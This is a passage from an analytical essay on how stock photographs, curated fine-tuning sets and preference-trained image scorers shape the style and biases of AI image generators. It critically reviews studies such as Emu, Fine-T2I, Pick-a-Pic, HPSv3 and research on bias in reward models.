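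A second route is licensing. Wolff reports that major agencies have licensed their images and keywords to AI companies for training. Not every deal with an AI company covers training, however. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, describes the deal Getty announced with OpenAI in June 2026 as a display agreement, and permission to display a picture doesn't include the right to train on it.

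Agencies have also built their own generators. In 2023 Getty and the chipmaker NVIDIA released one trained exclusively on Getty's library. Getty pays contributors partly by their share of the training set and partly by the revenue the generator earns. Its chief executive, Craig Peters, says the company also designed the generator to avoid legal trouble. That rules out brands and celebrities, and it raises problems with the Empire State Building, tattoos and some firework displays, because somebody might claim rights over them. Legal risk therefore affects how the generator depicts an ordinary city, and its pictures of New York may leave out the Empire State Building.

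Wolff argues that licensed pictures with accurate keywords make generators less biased. She cites a Bloomberg analysis in which only 3% of the judges that Stable Diffusion drew appeared to be women, compared with 34% of judges in the United States. Her case for licensing is reasonable on consent and payment, but her claim about bias is untested, since she gives no such count for a generator trained on licensed stock. She also acknowledges that stock searches have often returned one-sided results on race and gender, which agencies have tried to correct with new collections and search filters.

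### Getty as rights holder and AI supplier

Getty sued one maker of image generators and later sold a generator itself. Malevé thinks the two actions are consistent, and his argument starts with a problem in Getty's complaint. To show harm, Getty had to present generated pictures that resembled its own, but the ones it chose were so grotesque that no magazine would buy them instead of the originals. Convincing imitations could have weakened the case too, because a judge might think that photographs a model can imitate so easily are too generic to deserve much protection.

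Malevé then uses Frosh's chain of guesses to argue that a stock agency was already a kind of prediction machine. He thinks the important difference between Getty and Stability AI is ownership, since Getty acquires pictures by contract and Stability AI scraped them. Getty's own generator combines the new technology with the old contracts, and Malevé reads the lawsuits as a step towards companies like Getty taking over the technology.

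The complaint, the generator and the payment scheme are matters of fact, but the rest is interpretation, and some of it is doubtful. Malevé calls Getty's pictures quintessentially generic, which fits the commercial catalogue much better than the news and sports photographs, including those of footballers in the complaint. A takeover also looks less likely now than when he wrote. Ray (2026), in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*, reports that Getty has called off its $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock, another large agency, after a regulatory hurdle in the United Kingdom. Getty now plans to enter bankruptcy protection, which Stout, in *Getty Images Chapter 11*, attributes to debt and legal bills, with AI also eroding its margins.

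### Meyer's "platform realism"

In *“Platform Realism”. AI Image Synthesis and the Rise of Generic Visual Content*, Meyer calls the look of generated pictures "platform realism", a term he takes from Jacob Birken. It is a style of generic images fitted to text descriptions, consumers' expectations and existing images. He argues for it in three steps, which he calls legibility, plausibility and pastness.

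Meyer argues that a prompt works more like a search command than a description, steering the model towards pictures that people have labelled in a certain way. Stock photographs are an extreme case of labelled pictures, because photographers stage them to illustrate a concept. A request for a sunny park therefore returns what pictures of sunny parks have in common rather than a particular park.

The first part of this fits how image generators learn, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A model that had learned its data perfectly would produce parks as varied as those in the data, including some odd ones, so something else must narrow the range.

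In the second step Meyer describes, developers filter the training data by predicted taste, and companies such as Midjourney then record which results their customers enlarge, share and like. The filtering is well documented, and Taylor and colleagues have measured some of its effects. But it doesn't explain why generated pictures look like stock photographs, since Meyer notes that LAION's top-scoring pictures are often watercolours of exotic streets.

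Meyer's example of the stock look is Midjourney. Version 5, released in March 2023, switched to a generic stock-photograph style by default and showed more ethnic variety, but version 5.1 made whiteness the norm again. Meyer infers that customers hadn't liked the variety. He illustrates the change in the default with pictures he generated from the prompt "family" in March and June 2023, but these can't show that customers' reactions caused it.

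The last step, pastness, starts from the fact that training data stop at a certain date. Meyer argues that models can only recombine what came before, so their pictures imitate older media and tend towards nostalgia. His examples are mostly by artists who wanted that effect, such as Boris Eldagsen, whose imitation of 1940s photography won a prize in 2023 before he withdrew it. They show that models are good at making pictures look old on request, but they give little evidence of what a model does by default, which researchers have since measured.

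### When nobody names a country

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tests for assumptions built into image models. The researchers gave five openly available generators prompts for 36 kinds of subject, from houses and snacks to farmers and weddings. Some prompts named China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States, and others named no country. They asked for traditional and modern versions of each subject, and for one with no period specified. The prompt templates contained the word "photorealistic", so the results concern pictures meant to look like photographs.

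To compare countries, the researchers turned every picture into a CLIP embedding and sorted each model's pictures into clusters of similar ones. Each country then had a list of shares, such as 30% of its pictures in the first cluster and 5% in the second. The similarity of two countries' lists is

h = 2c(1 − J) / (c + 1 − J)

where c is the cosine similarity of the lists and J is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Identical lists give h = 1.

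The closest match was between pictures for the United States and pictures for no country, at 0.892, followed by China and Korea at 0.888 and Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. The five models barely differed on this, even though one of them, Qwen-Image, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. In all five, pictures for the United States and for no country also tended to look modern, which fits poorly with Meyer's claim about nostalgia.

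"American" may be too precise a word for this default. None of the six countries is in Europe or Latin America, so a picture that looked vaguely German or Australian would probably have been close to the American ones too. The prompts were also in English. The numbers do support the claim that a prompt without a country gives a picture closer to one rich western country than to any of the other five. The researchers blame unbalanced training data in general, but they tested finished models and didn't examine the contribution of stock photographs.

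A smaller test suggests that the default also applies to the medium. The researchers asked two editing models to transform pictures into the style of various countries. Pictures for the United States stayed photographic, while those for other countries often became drawings or paintings. The finding is qualitative, and the word "style" may have encouraged the drawings and paintings, although the prompts for the United States used the same word.

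### Scores that bottomed out

*Exposing Blindspots* also followed pictures through five rounds of editing, each with an instruction to change the image to represent a given subject in a given country. Seventeen experts, two or three per country, rated pictures of their own country from 1 to 5 for image quality and for cultural representation, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

The average fell by roughly half for four of the five editing models and hardly changed for the fifth, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Scores from an aesthetic predictor (not LAION's) also fell, from between 4.0 and 4.4 to about 3.0. They followed the human ratings fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.78, but often stayed between 3.0 and 3.5 on pictures that people rated 1. CLIPScore, which estimates how well a picture matches its prompt, rose slightly.

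The aesthetic score fell as the pictures got worse, but it did not reflect how bad they had become. A developer who filtered pictures by this score would still keep some that local experts consider worthless. It is harder to say how much of the damage was cultural, because the human score combines image quality with cultural accuracy. A badly blurred picture of a Nigerian wedding would lose points even if every garment were right. Ratings for the United States fell about as steeply as those for Nigeria, and those for Kenya fell far less, which suggests that much of the decline was general deterioration.

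### Pictures passed back and forth

Another way to find a model's defaults is to let it run without a person guiding it. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture from a prompt. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 deliberately varied starting prompts, at seven settings of the randomness in LLaVA's descriptions, for 700 runs in total.

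One run began with a prime minister studying papers on a fragile peace deal, passed through people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room with nobody in it. Other runs ended on stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or palatial interiors. More randomness made the descriptions vary more from round to round, but the runs still ended on much the same scenes.

The researchers sorted the 700 endings into 12 groups using k-means clustering, which divides any collection into however many groups the user requests. They chose 12 with a rule of thumb about when further groups stop helping, so the number needs careful interpretation. When they analysed each randomness setting separately, the endings needed more groups. Some of the 12 are also broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light. Still, the narrowing is hard to dispute, since very different prompts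 kept leading to the same few kinds of scene.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that a similar loop settled even sooner, with each picture generally very similar to the one before it from the second round onward. This shows that a loop becomes stable, but not that different loops settle on the same kind of picture.

As a possible explanation for the motifs, Hintze and colleagues suggest that training sets may contain too much stock photography, tourist imagery and other commercial material. In a Scimex news item, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, Hintze says he thinks the pattern comes largely from bias in the data. In *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026) go further and describe the motifs as coming from stock photos,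 which the experiment didn't establish. They also reject Hintze and colleagues' comparison with stories that people simplify as they retell them, arguing that it overlooks how unequally the world's pictures and captions are produced and distributed.

Two details make the stock-photograph explanation less certain. When the researchers combined four image generators with four describing models, the choice of describer accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per round, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. This result concerns the amount of change, not the final motif, but it is a reason to look beyond the generator's training pictures. The describer also had instructions to use "vivid, artistic terms", which could easily turn a plain lighthouse into a stormy one after a few rounds. The final images look at least as much like the landscapes and street scenes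 that LAION's predictor rates highly as like photographs of office workers.

### Photographers who stopped uploading

The supply of examples also depends on what photographers do once they learn that their work is training data. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues studied this in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024), using Unsplash, a stock site where most pictures are free to use. In August 2020 Unsplash took 25,000 nature photographs that its editors had picked earlier and released them for research and commercial use, including AI training. Contributors weren't paid and couldn't opt out, though they could delete their pictures or accounts.

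More pictures met the criteria than Unsplash needed, and its database query took 25,000 of them in no deliberate order, so the selection was close to random. The researchers compared 8,298 contributors who had at least one picture in the set with 3,754 who had eligible pictures but none selected.

After the release, the first group uploaded about one picture fewer per month than the comparison predicted, a fall of 37%. Contributors with several pictures in the set cut their uploads by 45%, and those with a single picture by 22%. The effect was stronger among people with professional equipment, and it grew after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion became public. Most people seem to have left their old work up and added less. By May 2023 about 4.5% of the affected accounts had gone, compared with 3.8% of the others, and the released pictures were slightly more likely than the others to still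 be online.

The 37% should be read with caution because the affected contributors had been uploading more than twice as often as the comparison group. If everyone had lost interest at the same percentage rate, the affected group would still have shown a larger drop in pictures per month. Several checks suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The gap between the groups had been steady for the 18 months before the release, and a statistical model better suited to percentage changes gave broadly similar results, although the heaviest uploaders had a large effect on those results. Among 1,084 people who also used Instagram, those with released pictures cut their uploads to Unsplash but not to Instagram.

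The change affected which pictures people uploaded as well as how many. New pictures from the affected group became about 5% more similar, on average, to pictures already on the site, judging by contributors' keywords. Most of this increase disappears when the researchers compare each person's uploads with their own earlier ones, so individual photographers hardly changed their subjects, and the shift came mainly from who was still uploading. Uploads of the kind Unsplash's editors would select also fell sharply.

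A later training set drawn from the same site would therefore contain relatively more work by hobbyists and by people who don't mind this use, and more pictures like the ones already there. Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalogue would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39%. This extrapolation assumes that people would react the same way if everybody's work were included. The effect on the quality of generated pictures is even more speculative, because the researchers trained no image generator and took the relationship between training data and quality from studies of other tasks.

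Payment might change the pattern, and Shutterstock has announced a fund for contributors whose work goes into AI datasets. Unsplash launched a paid service in 2022 that forbids AI training, and the contributors with released pictures were three times as likely as the comparison group to join it. Some of the photographers who care most about the matter have thus moved their work to a service that doesn't let developers train on it.

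### Separating stock from everything else

The web also contains shop pictures, holiday snapshots, tourist sites and art, and developers filter this data and tune their models. Any of these sources or steps could lead a generator to produce a smiling, well-lit, vaguely American family. To isolate the effect of stock photographs, a developer would train one generator on a normal mix and another on the same mix with the stock pictures replaced by an equal number of other photographs. The replacements would need to show the same subjects and have equally good captions. Otherwise the second model might differ because it had seen fewer offices or learned the meanings of words less well. A third model, trained on the stock pictures with ordinary web captions, would separate the influence of the images from that of the keywords.

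Getty's generator was trained only on pictures from one agency, but it differs from Stable Diffusion in too many other ways for a comparison of their outputs to isolate the effect of the training data. Hintze and colleagues propose varying the training data and observing where the loops end. This would be a good test, but they leave it for future work.

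## A few thousand hand-picked images for fine-tuning

To measure what stock photographs contribute to an image generator, a developer would have to train the generator again without them. Fine-tuning pictures are easier to study because there are far fewer of them and the developer can compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Emu*. They trained a generator at Meta on 1.1 billion image-text pairs, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 hand-picked pictures. They called the fine-tuning "quality-tuning" and, as far as they knew, were the first to stress its importance for making generated pictures attractive.

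### From billions of pictures to 2,000

The team started with billions of images. Automatic filters removed offensive content and images with a lot of text, poorly matched captions or low aesthetic scores, which left a few hundred million. The team then filtered the rest by size and shape, used a classifier to balance subjects such as portraits, food, animals and cars, and cut the pool to 200,000 with the help of company data such as the number of likes.

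People looked at the pictures only after the filters had run. Trained generalists removed those of low or medium quality, which left 20,000, and specialists who understood photography chose the best 2,000. At most about one picture in a million was kept. The specialists saw only what the filters had let through, so the people who clicked "like" also influenced the result.

The specialists followed a written guide that called for compositions based on professional conventions such as the rule of thirds, which places the subject about a third of the way across the frame. Light should come from an angle, and colours should be vibrant, with strong contrast. The background should be uncluttered but not dull, and the subject of a portrait should fit inside the frame. Specialists were to avoid monochromatic pictures, dim light and unflattering angles. They also had to say whether each picture was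 among the best they had ever seen of its subject.

These rules would exclude much admired photography, including most black-and-white work and many tightly cropped faces. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are "subjective and culturally dependent", and they expect the method to work for other tastes too. They don't give the number of specialists or say where the specialists came from.

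### What 2,000 pictures changed

To test the result, the team showed people pairs of pictures that different models had made from the same prompt. The prompts came from PartiPrompts, a standard set of 1,600, and from a set of 2,100 based on what real users ask for. SDXL was a leading open model at the time. The remaining percentages are ties.

| Tuned Emu against | Question | Prompts | Preferred tuned Emu | Preferred the other |
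|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu before tuning | Visual appeal | PartiPrompts | 82.9% | 15.4% |
| Emu before tuning | Visual appeal | User-based | 91.2% | 7.9% |
| Emu before tuning | Match to prompt | PartiPrompts | 36.7% | 21.0% |
| Emu before tuning | Match to prompt | User-based | 47.9% | 18.5% |
| SDXL | Visual appeal | PartiPrompts | 68.4% | 29.5% |
| SDXL | Visual appeal | User-based | 71.3% | 27.5% |

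Most of the improvement came from tuning on only 100 pictures, a number one person could pick in an afternoon. Before tuning, Emu beat SDXL on visual appeal 24.8% of the time. After tuning on a random 100 of the 2,000 pictures, it won 60.3% of the time, and after tuning on all 2,000 it won 67.0% of the time.

Dai and colleagues think so few pictures are enough because the untuned model could already make attractive images, but didn't do so consistently. If they are right, fine-tuning only has to make such images more likely. It probably also helps that the chosen pictures have so much in common. One might show a corgi and another a glass of juice, but nearly all of them push the model towards strong colours, angled light and a clear subject.

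The team trained the model for up to 15,000 steps with 64 pictures per step, so each of the 2,000 pictures could appear about 480 times. They stopped while the training loss was still falling, because training too long on such a small set reduces the range of things a model can draw.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the specialists' taste, though. People wrote new captions for the 2,000 pictures, which Dai and colleagues think explains the better match to prompts. The team also raised a training setting called noise offset from 0.02 to 0.1, which they say makes high-contrast pictures easier to generate and so contributes to the pictures' appeal. Their test of set size, which they describe as one of quality against quantity, varied only the quantity, because every subset came from the same 2,000 pictures. A better control would be to tune a second copy of the model on 2,000 random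 pictures, with equally careful captions and the same settings. The model tuned on the chosen pictures would very likely still do better, but by an unknown margin.

### What Emu's tests left out

Dai and colleagues report that tuning did not reduce the model's generality, meaning its ability to draw whatever a prompt asks for. The results on how well images matched their prompts support this. Tuned Emu also beat SDXL by a wider margin on prompts for sketches, cartoons and other stylised pictures than it did across all prompts.

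The tests did not measure how much the pictures for a single prompt differ from one another, so a model that drew the same sunlit corgi every time would pass them all. The people judging visual appeal didn't see the prompts, so an attractive picture could win even if the prompt had asked for something dreary. Those judging the match to the prompt did see it, but were told to ignore appeal.

Some loss of variety seems likely, since Dai and colleagues describe quality-tuning as restricting the model's output to a high-quality subset. *SeFi-Image* similarly says that fine-tuning narrows what its model produces. It also reports a diversity score, but its before-and-after comparison is for reinforcement learning, where the score for English prompts rose slightly, from 0.197 to 0.207.

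### Fine-tuning sets in 2026

By 2026, models were selecting many of the images. In *Fine-T2I*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an open fine-tuning set because companies rarely release theirs and high-quality images often cost more than $10 each. Alibaba's *Wan-Image* (2026), *SeFi-Image* and Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* each describe a set made for the developer's own generator.

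| Set | Images | Sources | Who or what chose | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu, Dai and colleagues | 2,000 | Internal pool of billions | Filters, then people | Written guide |
| Fine-T2I, Ma and colleagues | 6.1 million generated, 168,424 photographs | Two image generators; Pexels, Pixabay and Unsplash | Aesthetic predictor; also a vision-language model for generated images | Above 5.5 for generated images, at least 6.5 for photographs |
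| *SeFi-Image* | About 650,000 | Open data and internal collections, including 200,000 Chinese text-rich images | Vision-language models and fixed rules | Minimum scores, values not given |
| *Wan-Image* | Not given | Large image repositories | People or models | Stricter than in pre-training, values not given |
| *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* | Not given | Pictures collected for priority subjects | Not given | Not given |

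The larger sets are used differently from Emu's. SeFi-Image's developers trained for 10,000 steps with 192 images per step, using each image about three times. Alibaba reports 13,000 steps with roughly 4,000 examples per step, or some 52 million examples including repeats, but doesn't say how many different images they came from.

About 97% of Fine-T2I is synthetic. Ma and colleagues used a language model to write prompts and two generators, Z-Image and FLUX.2, to turn them into pictures. Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, a separate model from LAION's, then picked the best of up to three attempts. A picture also had to score above 5.5 and pass a check by a vision-language model. Ma and colleagues report removing over 95% of their initial candidates, but most of the removals were duplicate prompts. About 30% of the generated pictures passed the final checks.

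They wanted human judgement for the photographs because automatic scorers can misjudge subtle choices of light and composition, so they used sites where photographers and other creators choose and upload the pictures. They wrote that they "trust the taste of professional photographers". The Unsplash pictures are the free set whose release led contributors to upload less.

But they then ran all of the photographs through the same predictor, with a stricter threshold of 6.5, so the photographers' taste counted only for pictures that the predictor also scored highly. Together with a rule against extremely large files, this removed 60% of the photographs. About 74% of the Unsplash pictures passed, 50% of those from Pexels and 20% of those from Pixabay, so Pixabay's share of the photographs fell from 39% to 19%. Unsplash's editors had already picked its pictures, so its high pass rate may mean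 that the predictor gives high scores to the kind of pictures they like, though the collections could also differ in subject and technical quality.

In a comparison that Emu lacked, Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of one generator with the same settings, one each on Fine-T2I and two older open sets. Volunteers judged the results for 500 prompts and preferred the copy tuned on Fine-T2I. This is good evidence that the choice of set matters, but the sets differ in size, subject and captions as well as in taste.

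The other developers reveal less about their choices. SeFi-Image's developers used vision-language models to score each picture from 1 to 5 for qualities such as aesthetics and composition. They rejected pornography, severe violence, watermarks, heavy blur, unreadable key text, obvious artifacts and politically sensitive content. They define technical quality but not political sensitivity, so readers can't tell whether the filter covers all protests and politicians or only some. Rejecting these pictures wouldn't remove everything the model had learned about such subjects in pre-training, but it could leave the model's pictures of them less polished than its other pictures. Comparing the two would be fairly easy.

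Alibaba's team searched for pictures using several example pictures at once, because a look or a type of composition is hard to put into words. They scored pictures on more than 20 dimensions, including watermarks, "greasy" textures and signs that a picture was AI-generated. They also filtered out pictures with large uniform backgrounds, which might include a snowfield or a stock photograph on plain white, because they thought such pictures would teach the model little.

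Baidu's team started with the kinds of images users want most, including posters, game screenshots, portraits, pictures of objects, and anime. For each category, they looked for high-quality images in a consistent style so that the model would learn its conventions. A model tuned this way should make conventional posters well, but is perhaps less likely to make unusual ones.

### Fixing defects and setting a style

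Some of these choices remove defects, while others set a style. Nearly everyone would call a stray watermark, a corrupted file or a sixth finger a defect. Favouring vibrant colours is a matter of style, as is Emu's rule against monochromatic pictures. Rejecting politically sensitive images serves neither purpose, since it could exclude a sharp, well-composed photograph of a protest.

Blur can be a defect or a deliberate choice, and the models that checked images for two of these datasets had to guess which the maker intended. The one that inspected Fine-T2I's generated pictures had instructions to reject "unintended" blur, and the one that annotated SeFi-Image's had instructions not to count an artistic blurred background as a defect. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that common quality scorers get this wrong because they can mark down motion blur or softness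 that an artist wanted.

How strictly developers apply a score also matters. A low threshold mostly removes pictures that few people would miss, while a high one keeps only those the scorer rates best. Emu's human selectors filtered in both ways. Generalists removed pictures with evident weaknesses, then specialists had to reject nine out of ten of the rest, and much of that choice must have depended on taste.

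Developers can also mistake their own taste for a correction. Baidu's team criticises another scorer for giving high marks to amateur photographs of group dancing in parks and to some black-and-white pictures, which it says most people would not consider aesthetically distinguished. The team may be right, but it offers no survey. It trained its own scorer on the choices of raters whose only instruction was to choose the picture they found more aesthetically pleasing. The team then used that scorer to make higher-rated pictures appear more often in pre-training, rather than only to remove bad ones.

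Ideas of quality also change over time. Ma and colleagues observe that people once preferred highly stylised generated pictures and now prefer ones that look like photographs. A set chosen for its style can therefore become dated, though a watermark would have been a defect in both periods.

### The case for an opinionated model

If a fine-tuning set will carry somebody's taste anyway, a developer could choose one taste and say so. Krea, which makes image generators, took this position in 2025. It worked with the developer Black Forest Labs on FLUX.1 Krea, which came out on 31 July, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* (2025). The announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calls the model "opinionated" and presents it as a way to avoid the oversaturated "AI look".

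Krea's team explained its reasons in a post quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025). The team found aesthetic scorers useful for removing bad images, but thought that using them to find good ones passed the scorers' biases on to the model. It found that LAION's scorer favoured women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. It also considered a model fine-tuned on "global" user preference to be suboptimal.

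*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of the same post, explains that mixing different tastes produces a bland compromise of simple symmetrical compositions, soft textures and poor colour, which satisfies nobody. It recommends pushing the model towards one clear artistic direction, and reports that fewer than a million excellent pictures were enough to do so. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes the resulting loss of variety as intentional.

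Averaged ratings can have this effect because a picture that everyone quite likes can outscore one that divides people, as with the votes behind LAION's predictor. If half of the raters love dark, grainy photographs and half love bright pastel ones, an inoffensive picture can score higher than both.

A model fine-tuned on an equal mix of grainy and pastel pictures would make each kind half of the time if it learned the set well, and with good captions a user could ask for either. Krea's argument is therefore more convincing against averaged ratings than against a varied set of examples. It has some practical support even against varied examples, because the team behind Krea's next model, Krea 2, found that tastes can conflict. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies for different kinds of picture and merged them, but later merges helped less as the improvements began to work against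 each other.

Openness is the more appealing part of the argument, because people who dislike a declared taste know to use a different model, while an averaged taste can look like no taste at all. But this only helps if users know whose taste they are getting, and they rarely do. Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.1 Krea dev*, describes "a focus on aesthetic photography", so users know what sort of pictures to expect but not who chose the examples or what they rejected.

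Taste is even harder to trace when one model's pictures become another's examples. FLUX.2 generated some of the pictures in Fine-T2I, a dataset that SeFi-Image's developers used in the training stage before their own fine-tuning. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, found no list of data sources for FLUX.2. SeFi-Image's users may therefore be getting a little of FLUX.2's taste, with no way to find out where that taste came from.

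Krea has moved away from a single taste. Lee and colleagues designed Krea 2 to cover many styles instead of "a single polished default", and users can steer it with reference images. The team used quality scores only to remove extremely poor pictures from the pre-training data. They also excluded AI-generated pictures because they found that even a small proportion biased the model's output. That finding is a reason for caution about sets like Fine-T2I.

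The finished model still reflects some of Krea's taste, because the team fine-tuned it on a small, hand-picked set of "highly aesthetic images" and Krea's own staff supplied the human ratings for a later stage. But when Krea (2026) released the model in June, it included the version from before post-training, so other developers can fine-tune that version on their own examples. This is more useful than a label to anyone able to fine-tune a 12-billion-parameter model, though most users will probably keep the version tuned to Krea's taste.

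## Image scorers trained on what raters prefer

Fine-tuning on hand-picked pictures uses only the chosen ones, but developers can also learn from the pictures that raters rejected when comparing images. They use image scorers trained on these comparisons to filter data, pick the best of several outputs, compare generators or tune a generator directly. At least ten of the 18 open-weight image generators on the public leaderboard LMArena in August 2026 had gone through some form of preference training, according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026).

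### From a click to a score

PickScore is a convenient example because its training data are public. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes the web app that collected them. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures and clicked the one they preferred, or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chose again. The same picture could therefore be the positive example in one comparison and the negative example in the next.

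The scorer gives picture y a score r(x, y) for prompt x. Two scores together give a predicted chance that the user will choose the first picture:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training makes these predictions fit the clicks. If the user chose picture y_w over picture y_l, the quantity to minimise is

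log(1 + exp(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)))

The training loss is large when the image raters rejected has the higher score, and close to zero when the image they preferred is well ahead. If raters judge the pair a tie, training moves the two scores closer together.

Training uses only the gap between the two scores, so the scorer never learns whether either picture was good. If both show a hand with six fingers, the one with nicer light still becomes a positive example. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training objectives of several well-known scorers reduce to this formula. The scorers therefore differ mainly in their starting network and in whose choices they were trained on.

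PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model that matches pictures with text, and HPSv3 starts from a larger vision-language model. *ImageReward* (2023) and *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describe the data behind the second and third scorers in the table.

| Scorer | Training comparisons | Who chose | What they had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 583,747 | 4,375 users of the web app | Which image they "personally prefer" |
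| ImageReward | 136,892 | Recruited annotators | Match to prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then an overall ranking |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 | Recruited annotators | Personal aesthetic appeal, match to prompt and image quality |
| HPSv3 | About 1.5 million | Screened raters, Midjourney users and people behind earlier sets | For the screened raters, overall preference, not only the match to the prompt |

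Kirstain and colleagues recruited their users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and wanted people who were making pictures for their own purposes. On 500 test comparisons, PickScore's accuracy was 70.5%. The LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, reached 56.8%, the same as random guessing under a scoring rule that gives partial credit for ties. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because the researchers' friends and colleagues reached 68.0%, but these people were guessing a stranger's choice without knowing what the stranger had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often selects more attractive pictures than CLIP does, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt.

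### How HPSv3 leaves out disagreement

HPSv3 screened both raters and votes to make the choices more reliable. Twenty professional artists first compared 600 pairs of pictures, with about 80% agreement. To qualify, a rater had to match the artists' answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone who shares the artists' view on 70% of pairs would pass about one time in four, and someone who shares it on 90% would nearly always pass. If 80% agreement means that a typical artist sided with the majority on 80% of pairs, that artist would fail more than a third of the time.

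Between 9 and 19 qualified raters then judged each new pair, and the team trained only on pairs with a confidence score of at least 95%. This score differs from the share of votes, since one published example has a confidence of 0.98 with eight of nine raters in agreement. If eight out of nine is generally enough, a pair that divides people 95 to 5 would survive about 93% of the time, and a pair that divides them 70 to 30 only about 20%. When the more divisive pair did survive, at most one of its nine votes would come from the 30% minority.

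The 95% rule applies to about 650,000 of the 1.5 million training pairs. The rest come from Midjourney users' choices and from the data used for the three older scorers, although a filtering model also selected the pairs from HPSv2's data.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, object that the discarded pairs are where unconventional taste would appear. They also note that 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40. HPSv3's developers consider the raters' ages an advantage, saying that such raters know current trends and capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers".

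The objection is fair, but raters may also split because two pictures of a dog are equally good, and dropping that pair loses little. The rule can't distinguish it from a pair in which a third of people love the grainy picture and the rest hate it. The filtering also didn't make HPSv3 worse at predicting ordinary users' choices. It reached 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's test comparisons, slightly better than PickScore, though it has a much larger network and also trained on 350,000 of Pick-a-Pic's pairs.

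Raw choices can preserve minority tastes that are lost when ratings are averaged into a single score. Pick-a-Pic keeps an anonymous identifier for each user, so *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could model the tastes of 631 people separately.

### Where the scores lead a generator

To see what a scorer rewards, researchers can let a generator chase the score. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, did this with a method called ReNO. An image generator starts from random noise, and different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. ReNO leaves the generator alone and changes the noise ε in small steps:

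new ε = ε + η · gradient of [K(ε) + λ · r(x, G(ε, x))]

G(ε, x) is the picture the generator makes from the noise ε and the prompt x, η is the step size, and λ sets the weight of the score. K keeps the noise close to the kind the generator expects. After 100 steps, the researchers compared the new picture with the original. They used three fast generators and several scorers.

One set of non-sexual prompts asked for full-body photographs of men and women doing ordinary things, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. A classifier sorted the pictures into four levels of sexual content, and the researchers counted everything above the lowest. With PickScore, the share of such pictures rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

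The most likely source is PickScore's training data. Kirstain and colleagues blocked sexual prompts with a list of phrases, but acknowledged that some explicit prompts and images remained. Users who wanted explicit images presumably clicked on them. This is only an inference, because nobody has retrained PickScore without those images and repeated the test.

The second experiment used prompts that named an occupation but no race or sex, such as "photo of a doctor". The researchers first searched for noise that made the generator draw a particular kind of person from that prompt, such as a Black female doctor, and then used the score to alter the picture. They classified the people before and after the change by comparing each picture's CLIP embedding with the average embeddings of photographs of real people who had stated their own race and sex.

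With ImageReward and HPSv2, more than 80% of the people first classified as Black were classified as White afterwards. Among all people first classified as non-White, the share reclassified as White was 76% for ImageReward, 89% for HPSv2 and 36% for plain CLIP. People first classified as White nearly always kept that classification. HPSv2's developers had chosen their prompts and images to avoid bias.

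Whether the method raises or lowers the score affects how the people in the images are classified. When the researchers made the score as low as possible, people mostly kept their non-White classification, and some others were reclassified as Black. This test is useful because the starting noise came from a special search, so almost any change might have moved the generator back towards its usual doctor, who may well be White. Comparisons between scorers are rougher because the method gave each scorer a different weight λ. The classifications also depend on CLIP, which may confuse brighter lighting with a change of race.

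Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race or sex of the person shown. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest on average, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". For occupations, the scorers tended to give higher scores to pictures of whichever sex holds most of those jobs in the United States.

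This could happen even if the raters didn't prefer White people. The scorers might have inherited the pattern from CLIP or BLIP, or learned it from comparisons that images of White people won because the generators drew them with fewer mistakes. HPSv2 had a larger effect than plain CLIP, which suggests that preference training contributed, but the unequal weights make it hard to say how much.

### Attractive faces

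For attractiveness, there is more direct evidence about the raters. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank the faces in 20 sets of four. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face's attractiveness.

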